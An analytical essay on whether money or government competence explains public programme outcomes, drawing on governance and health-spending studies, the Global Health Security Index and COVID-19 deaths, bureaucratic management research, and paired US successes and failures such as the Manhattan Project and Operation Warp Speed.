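Many earlier studies had found that public spending made little difference to health or schooling. Rajkumar and Swaroop (2008), in *Public spending and outcomes*, tested whether the quality of government explained why. They cite a survey of 250 primary schools in Uganda, which on average received only 13% of the money budgeted for costs other than wages. Comparing that budget with the pupils' progress would have revealed very little about the effect of money that reaches a school.

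The two World Bank economists collected 228 observations from 91 countries for 1990, 1997 and 2003. Each observation combined the death rate of children under five, public health spending as a share of GDP, and expert ratings of corruption and of the bureaucracy. They allowed for income, women's literacy, access to safe water and several other differences, and let the effect of spending vary with the ratings. The corruption rating, G, runs from 0 for the most corrupt governments to 6 for the least. On their estimates, 1% more health spending went with a percentage change in child deaths of:

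0.083 − 0.087 × G

For a country with a good rating of 4.65, the change is 0.083 − 0.405, or a fall of about 0.32%. A similar estimate for primary schools used 101 observations from 57 countries and the share of children who fail to complete five years of schooling.

| Control of corruption | Child deaths, for 1% more health spending | Children not completing five years of school, for 1% more spending on primary schools |
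|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.32% | −0.70% |
| Average | −0.20% | −0.31% |
| Poor | −0.08% | +0.07% |

Both estimates for poor governance, and the one for schools with average governance, are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was much the same with the ratings of bureaucratic quality. All these figures are the effect of a 1% increase in spending, although the paper's introduction describes them as the effect of one more percentage point of GDP, which would usually be a far larger increase.

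At the sample's average death rate of 69 per 1,000 children, doubling health spending would be associated with about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 where governance is good, 9 where it is average and 4 where it is poor. Rajkumar and Swaroop concluded that spending has virtually no impact in badly governed countries, which is a little stronger than their evidence, because the last figure could easily be due to chance but could also be real. Such countries also tend to have higher death rates, so a smaller percentage fall can prevent more deaths. A 5% fall from 150 deaths per 1,000 prevents about 8, while a 20% fall from 10 deaths per 1,000 prevents 2.

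Governments may spend more on health because many children are dying, which would make the money look less useful than it is. To address this, Rajkumar and Swaroop used differences in spending that they could trace to countries' legal traditions. The results were broadly similar, though they accepted that this method would not convince everybody. Their health result also held when they left out developed countries. Still, experts who rate a country's bureaucracy may be influenced by what they already know about its hospitals.

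Later research has not settled whether good governance makes public spending more effective. *Public health spending, governance and child health outcomes* (Hu and Mendoza, 2013) used a larger database covering 136 countries from 1960 to 2005. It found that spending and the quality of governance both mattered for child mortality, but got mixed results on whether spending worked better where governance was good. In their earlier draft, *Public Spending, Governance and Child Health Outcomes* (2010), Hu and Mendoza found the same pattern as earlier researchers when they compared countries with one another. The results became mixed when they made more use of changes over time and tried other measures of governance.

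Two other studies, both covering 1996 to 2012, also produced conflicting results. Sommer (2020), in *Accountable Government Spending*, examined 74 low- and middle-income countries and found that the effect of health spending on child deaths depended on governance. *On the relationship between public health spending, governance and health outcomes*, a study of 43 African countries, found that spending improved health, but its results were mixed on whether governance changed that effect.

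On balance, money and good government both seem to save children's lives, but it is less certain that each makes the other more effective. Sceptics about security budgets therefore can't use these studies to show that money is wasted on badly run states, though the studies do show that two countries with the same budget can get very different results.

### How the best-prepared countries did in the pandemic

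COVID-19 tested almost every country's preparation for a rare disaster at about the same time, so researchers could study that preparation directly. They could compare the results with countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced the index. They used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and scored each country out of 100 based on the answers. The questions covered prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning political, social and other conditions that make a country more vulnerable to an outbreak. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, compared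 with an average of 40.2.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the index scores of 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with their pandemic records up to 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last, while New Zealand, 35th on the index, came first.

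This ranking is crude. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124%, which is impossible, and Norway's was below 1%, presumably because countries reported recoveries differently. Norway finished 26th, although it had 43 deaths per million people against 260 in the United States. But death rates alone also fit the index poorly. The United Kingdom had 495 deaths per million, while Australia and New Zealand had about 4 each.

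The pattern persisted in the autumn. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, found a correlation of +0.35 between countries' index scores and their reported death rates on 19 October 2020. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and this one would have been negative if higher scores had predicted lower death rates.

Baum and colleagues suggested ten reasons for the failure, including inequality, political leadership and geography. Islands such as New Zealand could close their borders more easily than countries in the middle of a continent. They also thought the index measured countries' capacities but not their leaders' willingness to use them. The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, for example, but political intervention kept its disease-control agency from applying their science. Using private companies was not a reliable remedy either. England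 gave testing and contact tracing to companies with no relevant experience, and the tracing performed poorly.

NTI had already defended the index in April 2020. *The U.S. and COVID-19* pointed out that the top score did not mean the United States was ready, and that the index had identified serious weaknesses. The country ranked 175th of 195 for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. This is a fair defence of the detailed scores but not of the overall ranking, because a country could come first despite scoring zero on something that might matter a great deal.

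### Counting the deaths properly

Better-prepared countries may also have looked worse than they were. They tend to test more people and keep better records, so they report a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. Many also have older populations, and the virus was much more dangerous to old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting, they used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times. To deal with age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A higher ratio means a worse result for a population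 of that age.

Suppose the American rates were 1 death for every 100 people over 65 and 1 for every 1,000 younger people. A country of a million people, of whom 100,000 are over 65, would have 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 expected deaths. A country of the same size with only 20,000 people over 65 would have 200 + 980 = 1,180. If each country lost 1,900 people, their overall death rates would be identical, but the ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 1.0 for the older country and 1.6 for the younger one.

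Before correcting for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the correction, it was −0.39, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. The age correction accounts for the change, since the first figure was already based on excess deaths rather than reported ones.

Wealth does not seem to explain the whole relationship. After Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for GDP per person, countries that scored five points higher on the index tended to have a ratio 0.21 lower, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.37. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

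Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had worked on the index at Johns Hopkins. They had an interest in showing that the index worked, though they declared no competing interests. To their credit, they also published a check that badly weakened their finding, in which they replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. A score five points higher on the index was then associated with a ratio 0.07 higher on the WHO's figures and 0.01 higher on *The Economist*'s. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

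The estimates differ most in the countries with the worst death records. Many countries in Africa and Asia do not reliably register deaths, so all three groups used statistical models to fill the gaps. In countries that scored below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspected that the other two groups relied too much on reported deaths, and cited a study in Zambia that found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

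They may be right, but a model has to estimate unrecorded deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts include the quality of its health system, the model could assign more deaths to badly prepared countries whether or not more people died there. Settling this would require better records. Excess deaths are easier to count in rich countries, and among 57 high-income countries the United States had only the 41st lowest ratio, despite having the highest score on the index.

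### Plans, money and effective government

Ledesma and colleagues also reported correlations for the parts of the index. The right-hand column below converts each correlation into a rough probability that a country in the top half on that measure has a lower death ratio than most countries, assuming both quantities follow a bell curve. A measure with no correlation to the death ratio would give 50%.

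| Measure | Correlation with the death ratio | Chance that a top-half country had a better-than-median result |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | 71% |
| Capacity of hospitals, clinics and care centres | −0.41 | 64% |
| Whole index | −0.39 | 63% |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 | 59% |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | 54% |
| Financing | −0.06 | 52% |

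Financing, in the last row, seems to mean commitments and arrangements to pay for preparation rather than the amount a country spends. The index lists it under compliance with international norms, beside reporting to the WHO and cross-border agreements. The correlation of −0.06 is therefore evidence that such arrangements give an observer very little information, but not that larger budgets have no effect.

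*Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) found that countries which exercised their plans had slightly more excess deaths. This result also needs careful interpretation, because the only possible scores for exercises were 0, 50 and 100, and 73% of countries scored 0. Such a coarse measure can't distinguish a demanding exercise from a token one.

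The result for government effectiveness is more impressive. This measure rates how well a government makes and carries out policy, which is close to what political scientists call state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It remained a strong predictor after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for income. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, and experts might have marked down governments that had already handled the pandemic badly. But the results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition, which came out before anybody had heard of COVID-19.

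The risk environment, the broader category that includes government effectiveness, was also the only one of the six categories associated with fewer deaths in all three sets of estimates. This makes it the most reliable of their findings, though it does not isolate the effect of good administration. The researchers tested each measure separately, so the figure for effective government may partly reflect things that tend to accompany it, such as better hospitals or greater public trust.

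Rose and colleagues, several of whom also worked for the index's makers, tried to compare many such influences at once. They used *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths for up to 128 countries, at several points in the first 500 days of each country's epidemic. Each one-point improvement on a 100-point scale of perceived corruption was associated with 1.9 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days and 3.7 fewer after 500 days. Social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths.

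But the researchers found more deaths in countries that scored better on political and security risk, a measure that includes government effectiveness. They thought well-governed countries might record more of their deaths. Corruption and political risk may also overlap too much for a statistical model to separate them. Being an island, which governments don't control, had a clearer effect. It was associated with 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 after 100 days and about 121 fewer after 500.

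### What an index can predict

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argued that critics expected too much of these scores. A country's death total on one date is a poor summary of how it did, because it ignores the economic and social damage, and because a government might do badly in the early months and well once there was a vaccine. Countries also changed their policies repeatedly, so comparing them at a single moment shows little about which policies worked.

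Stoto and colleagues also argued that preparedness indices are meant to find gaps, not to forecast results. They called capacities such as laboratories and trained staff "necessary, but not sufficient", because these will not save a country if its leaders fail to use them or the public does not trust the government. Governments can hold one another to promises about laboratories but can hardly hold one another accountable for the quality of their leaders.

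Rose and colleagues made a similar point about fire safety. An inspector can check whether a building has working alarms and whether its occupants have practised evacuating, but not whether they will leave when the alarm sounds. The comparison is good, but we have independent reasons to believe that fire alarms save lives. If an index never predicted results, it would be hard to know whether the gaps it identified were worth filling.

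The American and British results during COVID-19 show that a high score does not guarantee a good response. If these capacities were necessary, a low score would predict a poor response more reliably than a high score predicts a good one, much as low spending is more informative than heavy spending. But New Zealand scored 54.0 and Vietnam 49.1, and Baum and colleagues judged that both had responded well. Media reports cited by Rose and colleagues suggest New Zealand chose a strategy that avoided putting pressure on its weak points, so a state with modest capabilities can sometimes do well by recognizing its limits.

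Defending the indices this way means accepting that they don't measure whether leaders will use the plans and equipment they have, which is what someone deciding whether to trust a state most needs to predict. A budget total must leave out still more, because it doesn't even list the plans and equipment.

Comparing places within one country removes some of these difficulties, since they share a national government and have more similar records. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two preparedness indices with deaths in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia between March and December 2020. In the first of three periods, states that scored higher on either index reported more COVID-19 deaths. In the second, states that scored higher on one index had fewer excess deaths. Boyce found no other significant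 relationships, so problems with international data are probably not the only reason that preparedness scores predict outcomes poorly.

### Differences between agencies in the same state

National averages can hide large differences between agencies. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2013) used independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, for which 63 government organisations were responsible. The engineers recorded how much of each project was complete and how good the work was. Rasul and Rogger reported that 38% of the projects never started.

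They also surveyed how the organisations managed their staff. Organisations completed more of their work when officials had more autonomy to make decisions. An increase in autonomy of one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, was associated with an 18% higher completion rate. The same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14% lower completion rate. The version Rasul and Rogger published in 2018 also reported a positive relationship for autonomy and a negative one for incentives and monitoring.

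The result for incentives fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Rasul and Rogger's explanations include officials' competing tasks, badly aimed incentives and managers' subjective judgements of their staff. Since they did not experimentally change how any organisation was managed, performance could also have affected management. Ministers may watch failing agencies more closely and leave successful ones alone.

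*Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) found the same pattern in 3,600 projects run by Ghana's civil service, so the Nigerian result is unlikely to be a fluke. Neither study is a good argument against outside checks on results. The engineers' visits in Nigeria were such a check, and nobody could have compared the agencies without them.

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) has better evidence about causes. It covers 16 million purchases of ordinary goods that Russian public bodies made through electronic auctions between 2011 and 2016. It sorts the purchases by the wording of their contracts to compare the prices different buyers paid for nearly identical goods.

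In Russia, schools, hospitals and ministries buy goods through procurement officers, many of whom work with several organisations. Researchers can therefore separate an officer's effect on prices from an organisation's. If a hospital pays 100 roubles for a box of gloves through one officer and 80 through another, and a school pays the same two prices through the same officers, the difference probably comes from the officers. If the school pays less than the hospital whichever officer it uses, the organisation also affects the price. Best and colleagues used thousands of such combinations to estimate both effects, and found that prices fell sharply when organisations switched to more effective officers.

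Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, each for about half of that. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as a buyer at the 75th percentile, the government would have saved about 12% of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year. If those buyers did a quarter of the buying, they paid nearly twice as much as the better buyers for the same goods.

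The buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so they were not simply accepting worse service. This may be partly because procurement officers receive a flat salary, which gives them little reason to sacrifice everything else for a low price. The effective buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Measures of corruption were weak predictors of which buyers were effective, so removing dishonest officials would probably not have eliminated the difference between buyers.

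The quality of officials also changed how well a new policy worked. Russia sometimes favoured domestic manufacturers by paying suppliers of foreign goods only 85% of their winning bid. Best and colleagues estimated that this rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The likely reason is that ineffective officials had attracted few bidders before, and the rule encouraged more local firms to compete. A government that copies a successful policy from elsewhere may therefore get a different result, even if it spends the same amount.

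Buying gloves is much simpler than preparing for a pandemic, but one would expect differences to be smallest in simple purchases because supervisors can easily compare prices. Differences are probably at least as large in work such as maintaining stocks or investigating warnings, where supervisors have much less to compare. Russia's bureaucracy is unusually varied, however, so differences may be smaller in other countries.

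## When the same government has failed and succeeded

The Russian auction records cover good purchases as well as bad ones. Most arguments about government competence rely on stories instead, and people tend to collect stories of failure. Muehlhauser's reasons for concern in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War.

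Suppose a government runs 1,000 large programmes and 5% of them fail badly. A critic then has 50 disasters to write about. If half of the programmes failed, the critic would have 500, but a book with room for twenty would look much the same, so a reader couldn't tell from it which failure rate the government had.

Such a list is no better at showing why programmes fail. If all twenty had large budgets, money might do harm, or the government might give large budgets to everything it considers important, including the programmes that worked. Finding the causes requires looking at successes too.

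Even a successful project can supply examples for the list. One of the extracts Muehlhauser copied, from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a 1939 meeting where scientists asked for some money for experiments and the Army's representative replied with a tirade. The United States dropped two atomic bombs less than six years later, but a reader who knew only about that meeting would probably expect the project to fail.

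Comparing a failure with a success by the same government at a related task partly controls for other differences, because the country's wealth and constitution are roughly the same, and sometimes the agency is too. A reader can then compare how much money each programme had, how clear its goal was, who had authority, whether experts were in charge, how soon errors showed and whether the government funded rival approaches.

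### The atomic bomb

President Franklin Roosevelt learned in October 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and that Germany might be trying to build one. *The Manhattan Project*, an official Energy Department history (Gosling, 2010), reports that he responded by appointing an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met on 21 October. In its first report, the committee asked for four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government made its first payment, of $6,000, in February 1940.

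The chairman, Lyman Briggs, ran the National Bureau of Standards. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, names two other members, both ordnance officers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lyman Briggs*, Briggs was in poor health and had trouble finding the money physicists needed. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to create a research body that took over the committee and had better access to money. For security reasons, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, including Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who were leading the work on chain reactions.

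The committee's caution was partly reasonable. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, and nobody had enough enriched uranium to test whether one would work. But a British committee known as MAUD was studying the same question with fewer resources. By July 1941 it had concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal, could make a bomb in about two years. Two American reviews that summer found no immediate military use for uranium. The Americans had been in touch with MAUD since the previous autumn, so the state of the science can't fully explain their delay.

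The MAUD report and the attack on Pearl Harbor changed the American effort. By the spring of 1942, in Gosling's words, it had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". But the project went badly that summer. The Army had put Colonel James Marshall in charge of construction. He delayed buying a good site in Tennessee until he had studied it further, and nobody had the job of settling disputes between the Army and the scientists.

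On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days Groves moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. The goal and the science hardly changed in those two days, so this is better evidence that authority matters than a comparison of 1940 with 1943, by which time almost everything had changed.

The project had four possible ways to make the material for a bomb. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, using gaseous diffusion, magnets or centrifuges, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November Groves's superiors cancelled the centrifuge, which kept breaking down, and approved full-scale plants for the other three without building pilot plants first.

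This haste caused problems at the magnetic plant in Tennessee. Tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut down the first production line in December 1943, and the first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile, nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion, the method MAUD had recommended above all others. If the Americans had followed that advice and built only a diffusion plant, they would have been in serious trouble.

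Although Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, it was funding the physicist Philip Abelson's work on a fifth method of separating uranium, which used heat. The Uranium Committee had considered and dropped this method in 1940. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into the magnetic plant. Groves agreed to build a large version of Abelson's plant in Tennessee. Because two services had worked on uranium separately, a method that the main programme had rejected was still available, and Groves had the authority to use it.

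In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion. That total also covers plutonium, research and new towns, but if the government had insisted on the original estimate, it would not have had its bombs by 1945.

### A faulty test and a fast vaccine

In 2020 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was responsible for both a major failure and a major success. The failure was the first COVID-19 test from one of its agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The fullest account is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023).

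The CDC gave the job to a laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. The laboratory studied coronaviruses and had never been set up to manufacture tests. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people with experience in manufacturing, quality control and regulation. About 13 came, some part-time. Colleagues remembered the scientist pleading for staff from other parts of the agency, some of which wanted to keep their teams together.

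Another CDC laboratory made the chemicals for the kit, as well as copies of the virus's genetic material so that scientists could check that the test detected it. Staff normally kept these activities apart to avoid contamination, but the laboratory did both because outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks. Staff were also using about four versions of the quality-control procedures.

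The CDC sent kits to 110 public health laboratories in early February, and within days some laboratories found the kits did not work properly. CDC scientists later blamed contamination and a possible design flaw. Accounts differ on what officials knew beforehand. NPR's *CDC Report* (2020) described a final check on 6 February which suggested that the kit could fail 33% of the time, and reported that officials released it anyway. According to the inspector general, the CDC's analysis found that staff noticed a discrepancy only after shipping the kits. Either way, the CDC shipped the kits before completing quality control.

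The CDC had a working kit by late February, faster than it had produced tests in the past. But until other laboratories could verify the kit, only the CDC's own laboratory could test patients. As a result, a fault that would have been a nuisance if several tests had been in use delayed testing across the country.

More money for the CDC as a whole might not have prevented this. If the 20 extra people had cost $200,000 each for a full year, the total would have been $4 million, which is tiny for an agency that spends billions. The influenza laboratory produced a test every year, so it already employed people with the right skills, but nobody with enough authority moved them.

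Operation Warp Speed, which HHS ran with the Defense Department, began on 15 May 2020. Its stated goal, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), was to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had run vaccine development at a large drug company, and General Gustave Perna was an Army logistics specialist.

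The operation backed six vaccines based on three technologies. Two of the technologies had never produced a licensed vaccine but promised to be quick, and the third was older and better understood. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vaccine had a 30% chance of succeeding in time. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed with probability:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

The six vaccines' chances of success weren't independent, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably all have failed.

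Vaccine makers usually wait for good trial results before paying for the next stage. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, told the Senate that the government paid for factories, equipment and raw materials while the vaccines were in early trials or had not yet reached them. The government risked paying for doses nobody could use. But companies still had to complete trials with 30,000 to 50,000 volunteers each and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The operation saved time mostly by overlapping steps, whereas the CDC released its test before the checking was finished.

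The FDA authorised two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective in trials. Operation Warp Speed still missed some targets. By the end of January, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of what they were due to supply by the end of March. Vaccinating people was outside the operation's mission, so its success is little evidence of how well the rest of the health system did that job.

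Warp Speed also had a contamination problem much like the CDC's. It gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract, according to Good Morning America, and the company made two vaccines in one factory. In March 2021, ingredients of one were found in the other. Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and another House committee later estimated that Emergent's poor quality control had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reports that the company called this figure inaccurate. Americans were already receiving vaccines from other factories when the contamination was found, so a large failure at one contractor did not stop the programme.

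The operation deserves only some of the credit for the vaccines. Pfizer accepted a large advance order but no federal money to develop its vaccine, and might have succeeded without the operation. The vaccines also drew on years of public research. The government's clearest contribution was to make several vaccines available in large quantities sooner than companies would have risked on their own. The United States still fared poorly in the pandemic overall, as its death rate shows.

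### Two attempts to replace the FBI's case files

In 2001 the FBI still relied on paper files and an obsolete computer system to manage its investigations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) examined Trilogy, the FBI's programme to buy new computers, build a new network and improve its main investigative software. Trilogy began as a three-year project costing $379.8 million, and its cost grew to $581.1 million.

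The FBI originally planned software that would make its old case system usable through a web browser. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it decided that this was inadequate and ordered a new system, called Virtual Case File, which was a much harder task. Congress responded to the attacks by adding $78 million to speed up Trilogy, but the contractor finished the computers and network in April 2004, only one month before the original deadline.

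The software contractor delivered the first version of Virtual Case File in December 2003, on the accelerated schedule and two and a half years after the contract began. The FBI rejected it because it did not work as a case system. The inspector general blamed vague and changing requirements, weak contracts, turnover among managers and unrealistic schedules. The FBI abandoned Virtual Case File in 2005, after committing $170 million to it.

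Its replacement, Sentinel, also got into trouble. The FBI hired Lockheed Martin in 2006 to build it in four phases by the end of 2009. By the summer of 2010 the FBI had spent about $405 million of a budget that had grown to $451 million, and only two phases were complete. An outside estimate suggested that finishing the work the same way would take six more years and at least another $351 million.

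The FBI then took over the project. Its technology chiefs shrank the team and had it produce small pieces of working software that agents could try every two weeks. A trial with hundreds of users in October 2011 overloaded the hardware, so the FBI bought more before the launch. Sentinel replaced the old system in July 2012, more than two years late but roughly within the $451 million budget.

This was a modest success. Replacing one case system had taken eleven years and over $600 million, and some agents still complained about Sentinel's search function afterwards. The rescue is still useful evidence because the management changed while the agency, the goal and the budget stayed much the same. But the new managers achieved slightly less with the last $46 million than the rescue suggests, since they could build on Lockheed Martin's earlier work.

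### FEMA's recovery and relapse

FEMA, the federal disaster agency, failed, then succeeded, then failed again. On 24 August 1992 Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami and destroyed more than 25,000 homes. Large-scale federal help took days to arrive, and the county's emergency director publicly asked where the cavalry was. FEMA had spent much of the 1980s preparing for nuclear war, and presidents had often given its senior posts to supporters as a reward. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish it.

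In 1993 President Bill Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency services of Arkansas, as director of FEMA. Witt was the first director with experience managing emergencies. He shifted the agency's effort from preparing for nuclear war to preparing for ordinary disasters, and began moving people and supplies before a storm arrived. He also had direct access to the president. FEMA's responses to the Midwest floods of 1993 and the Los Angeles earthquake of January 1994 won wide praise, even though the agency had many of the same staff and worked under essentially the same law as before.

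FEMA lost some of these advantages after 2001. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. FEMA's director no longer had the same standing with the president. Michael Brown, who led FEMA from that year, had little background in disasters before he joined the agency in 2001.

In July 2004 FEMA brought federal, state and local officials together in Louisiana for a five-day exercise about an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. The storm flooded New Orleans, forced more than a million people to leave and destroyed over half a million buildings. Unlike the plans that Clarke criticised, the exercise did not assume good weather or smooth communications. But the officials left important parts of the resulting plan unfinished, including transport for people stranded by the flood, and FEMA postponed some follow-up work for lack of money.

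Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, thirteen months after the exercise, and killed well over a thousand people. Tens of thousands waited for days in the Superdome stadium and the convention centre, with too little food and water, before buses took them out. Within two weeks Congress had voted more than $60 billion for the response and recovery, a very small part of which would have paid to complete the plan.

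Some things went well. Around a million people left the region by road before the storm, under a traffic plan that Louisiana had revised after huge jams during a hurricane evacuation the year before. The Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department as FEMA, rescued more than 33,000 people. Its crews carry out rescues all year, and its local commanders could act without waiting for orders from Washington.

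Witt's experience can't explain the whole difference. Under Brown, FEMA had moved much faster when four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004. Florida had rebuilt its own emergency services after Andrew, and none of the four storms flooded a large city. Katrina was harder to handle than most of the disasters FEMA faced in the 1990s.

### What the successes had in common

The table applies the same questions to all eight programmes. The answers are judgements, and several are debatable.

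| Programme | Money | Clear goal? | Clear authority? | Relevant experts in charge? | When errors showed | Rival approaches funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Committee, 1939–41 | $6,000 at first, then modest grants | No | No | Partly | Slowly, through outside reviews | Yes, on a small scale |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2.2 billion | Yes | Yes, from September 1942 | Yes | Soon after each plant started up | Yes |
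| First CDC test, 2020 | $200,000–300,000 a year for the lead laboratory | Yes | No | In virology, but not in manufacturing | Within days of delivery | No |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly before the public received doses | Yes |
| Virtual Case File, 2001–05 | $170 million | No, it changed | No | Mostly no | After two and a half years | No |
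| Sentinel, 2006–12 | About $451 million | Mostly | Yes, from 2010 | Yes, from 2010 | Every few weeks, from 2010 | No |
| FEMA under Witt, 1993–2001 | Its normal budget, plus relief money | Yes | Yes | Yes | With each disaster | No |
| FEMA and Katrina, 2004–05 | Ample for terrorism, less for natural disasters | Divided | No | Mostly no | In the exercise, but officials did not correct them in time | No |

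Clear authority is the explanation that best fits the results. In each success, someone could make a decision and get the people or materials needed to carry it out. The CDC's lead scientist was responsible for the test but lacked that power. The two changes of management, from Marshall to Groves and at the FBI in 2010, also support this explanation. But organisations usually replace managers when things are going especially badly, and some improvement would often follow even without a new manager.

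Finding errors early matters almost as much, provided somebody can act on them. The Manhattan Project had as many breakdowns as any of the failures, but its managers found them in the factory, while there was still time to make changes, and they had other methods to fall back on. The CDC also learned of its error quickly, but only from the laboratories that were depending on the test. When Katrina hit, officials had known about many of the weaknesses for a year.

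The leaders of the successful programmes were experts in the work that was the main difficulty at the time, such as building factories or moving supplies. This was not the same as expertise in the underlying science. Groves was not a physicist, and the CDC's test failed even though the person making it was an expert on respiratory viruses. In the failures, knowledge of the difficult work was often available nearby. A clear goal also helped but was not enough, since the CDC had a very clear one.

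Funding rival methods was important for the bomb and the vaccines, where nobody knew which would work. It was much less relevant to Sentinel, because many organisations had already built case-management software. The Uranium Committee also funded several methods, but gave them too little for any to progress quickly.

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both needed huge budgets, which were not a sign of incompetence in either case. In 1940, a single laboratory machine would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235 with magnets. The first plans for the Tennessee plant called for 2,000 improved units to produce 100 grams a day. Warp Speed had to pay for factories before anybody knew which vaccines worked. But the FBI gained almost no speed from an extra $78 million, and FEMA improved in the 1990s mainly through better management.

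Private contractors worked on both the successes and the failures. They built most of the bomb factories, made all of the vaccines and wrote the rejected version of Virtual Case File. DuPont, which took charge of plutonium production, had warned Groves that success by 1945 was unlikely. The results seem to depend less on the use of private companies than on whether officials could choose contractors well, check their work and change course after failures.

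Four pairs cannot establish any of this firmly. Suppose that none of the six conditions has any effect, and that in every pair a coin toss decides whether the success or the failure has each one. The chance that a particular condition would belong to the success all four times is 1 in 16. With six independent conditions, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is:

1 − (15/16)⁶ ≈ 0.32

Hindsight makes the problem worse. People who know a project succeeded are more likely to call its leader decisive, and might have called the same person reckless if it had failed. For example, Groves ordered DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works the day before Fermi's team first achieved a chain reaction. Some of the praise also comes from interested parties, since Perna was describing his own operation and Gosling was writing for the department that inherited the bomb programme.

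The pairs were also chosen because their results differ so sharply. They show that one government can do both very well and very badly, but not how often it does either. In three of the pairs the failure came first, so the government may have succeeded later partly because it learned from the failure. The early uranium research, for example, gave the Manhattan Project much of its starting knowledge.

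### Building something and keeping watch

The Manhattan Project produced a usable bomb about two and a half years after its main construction decisions. Warp Speed took seven months to get its first vaccines authorised. Both were temporary projects with a testable product, and both could take staff and supplies from other work because the president had given them priority. A government can do this for only a few programmes at a time, because programmes that all have first call on the same engineers have no priority over one another.

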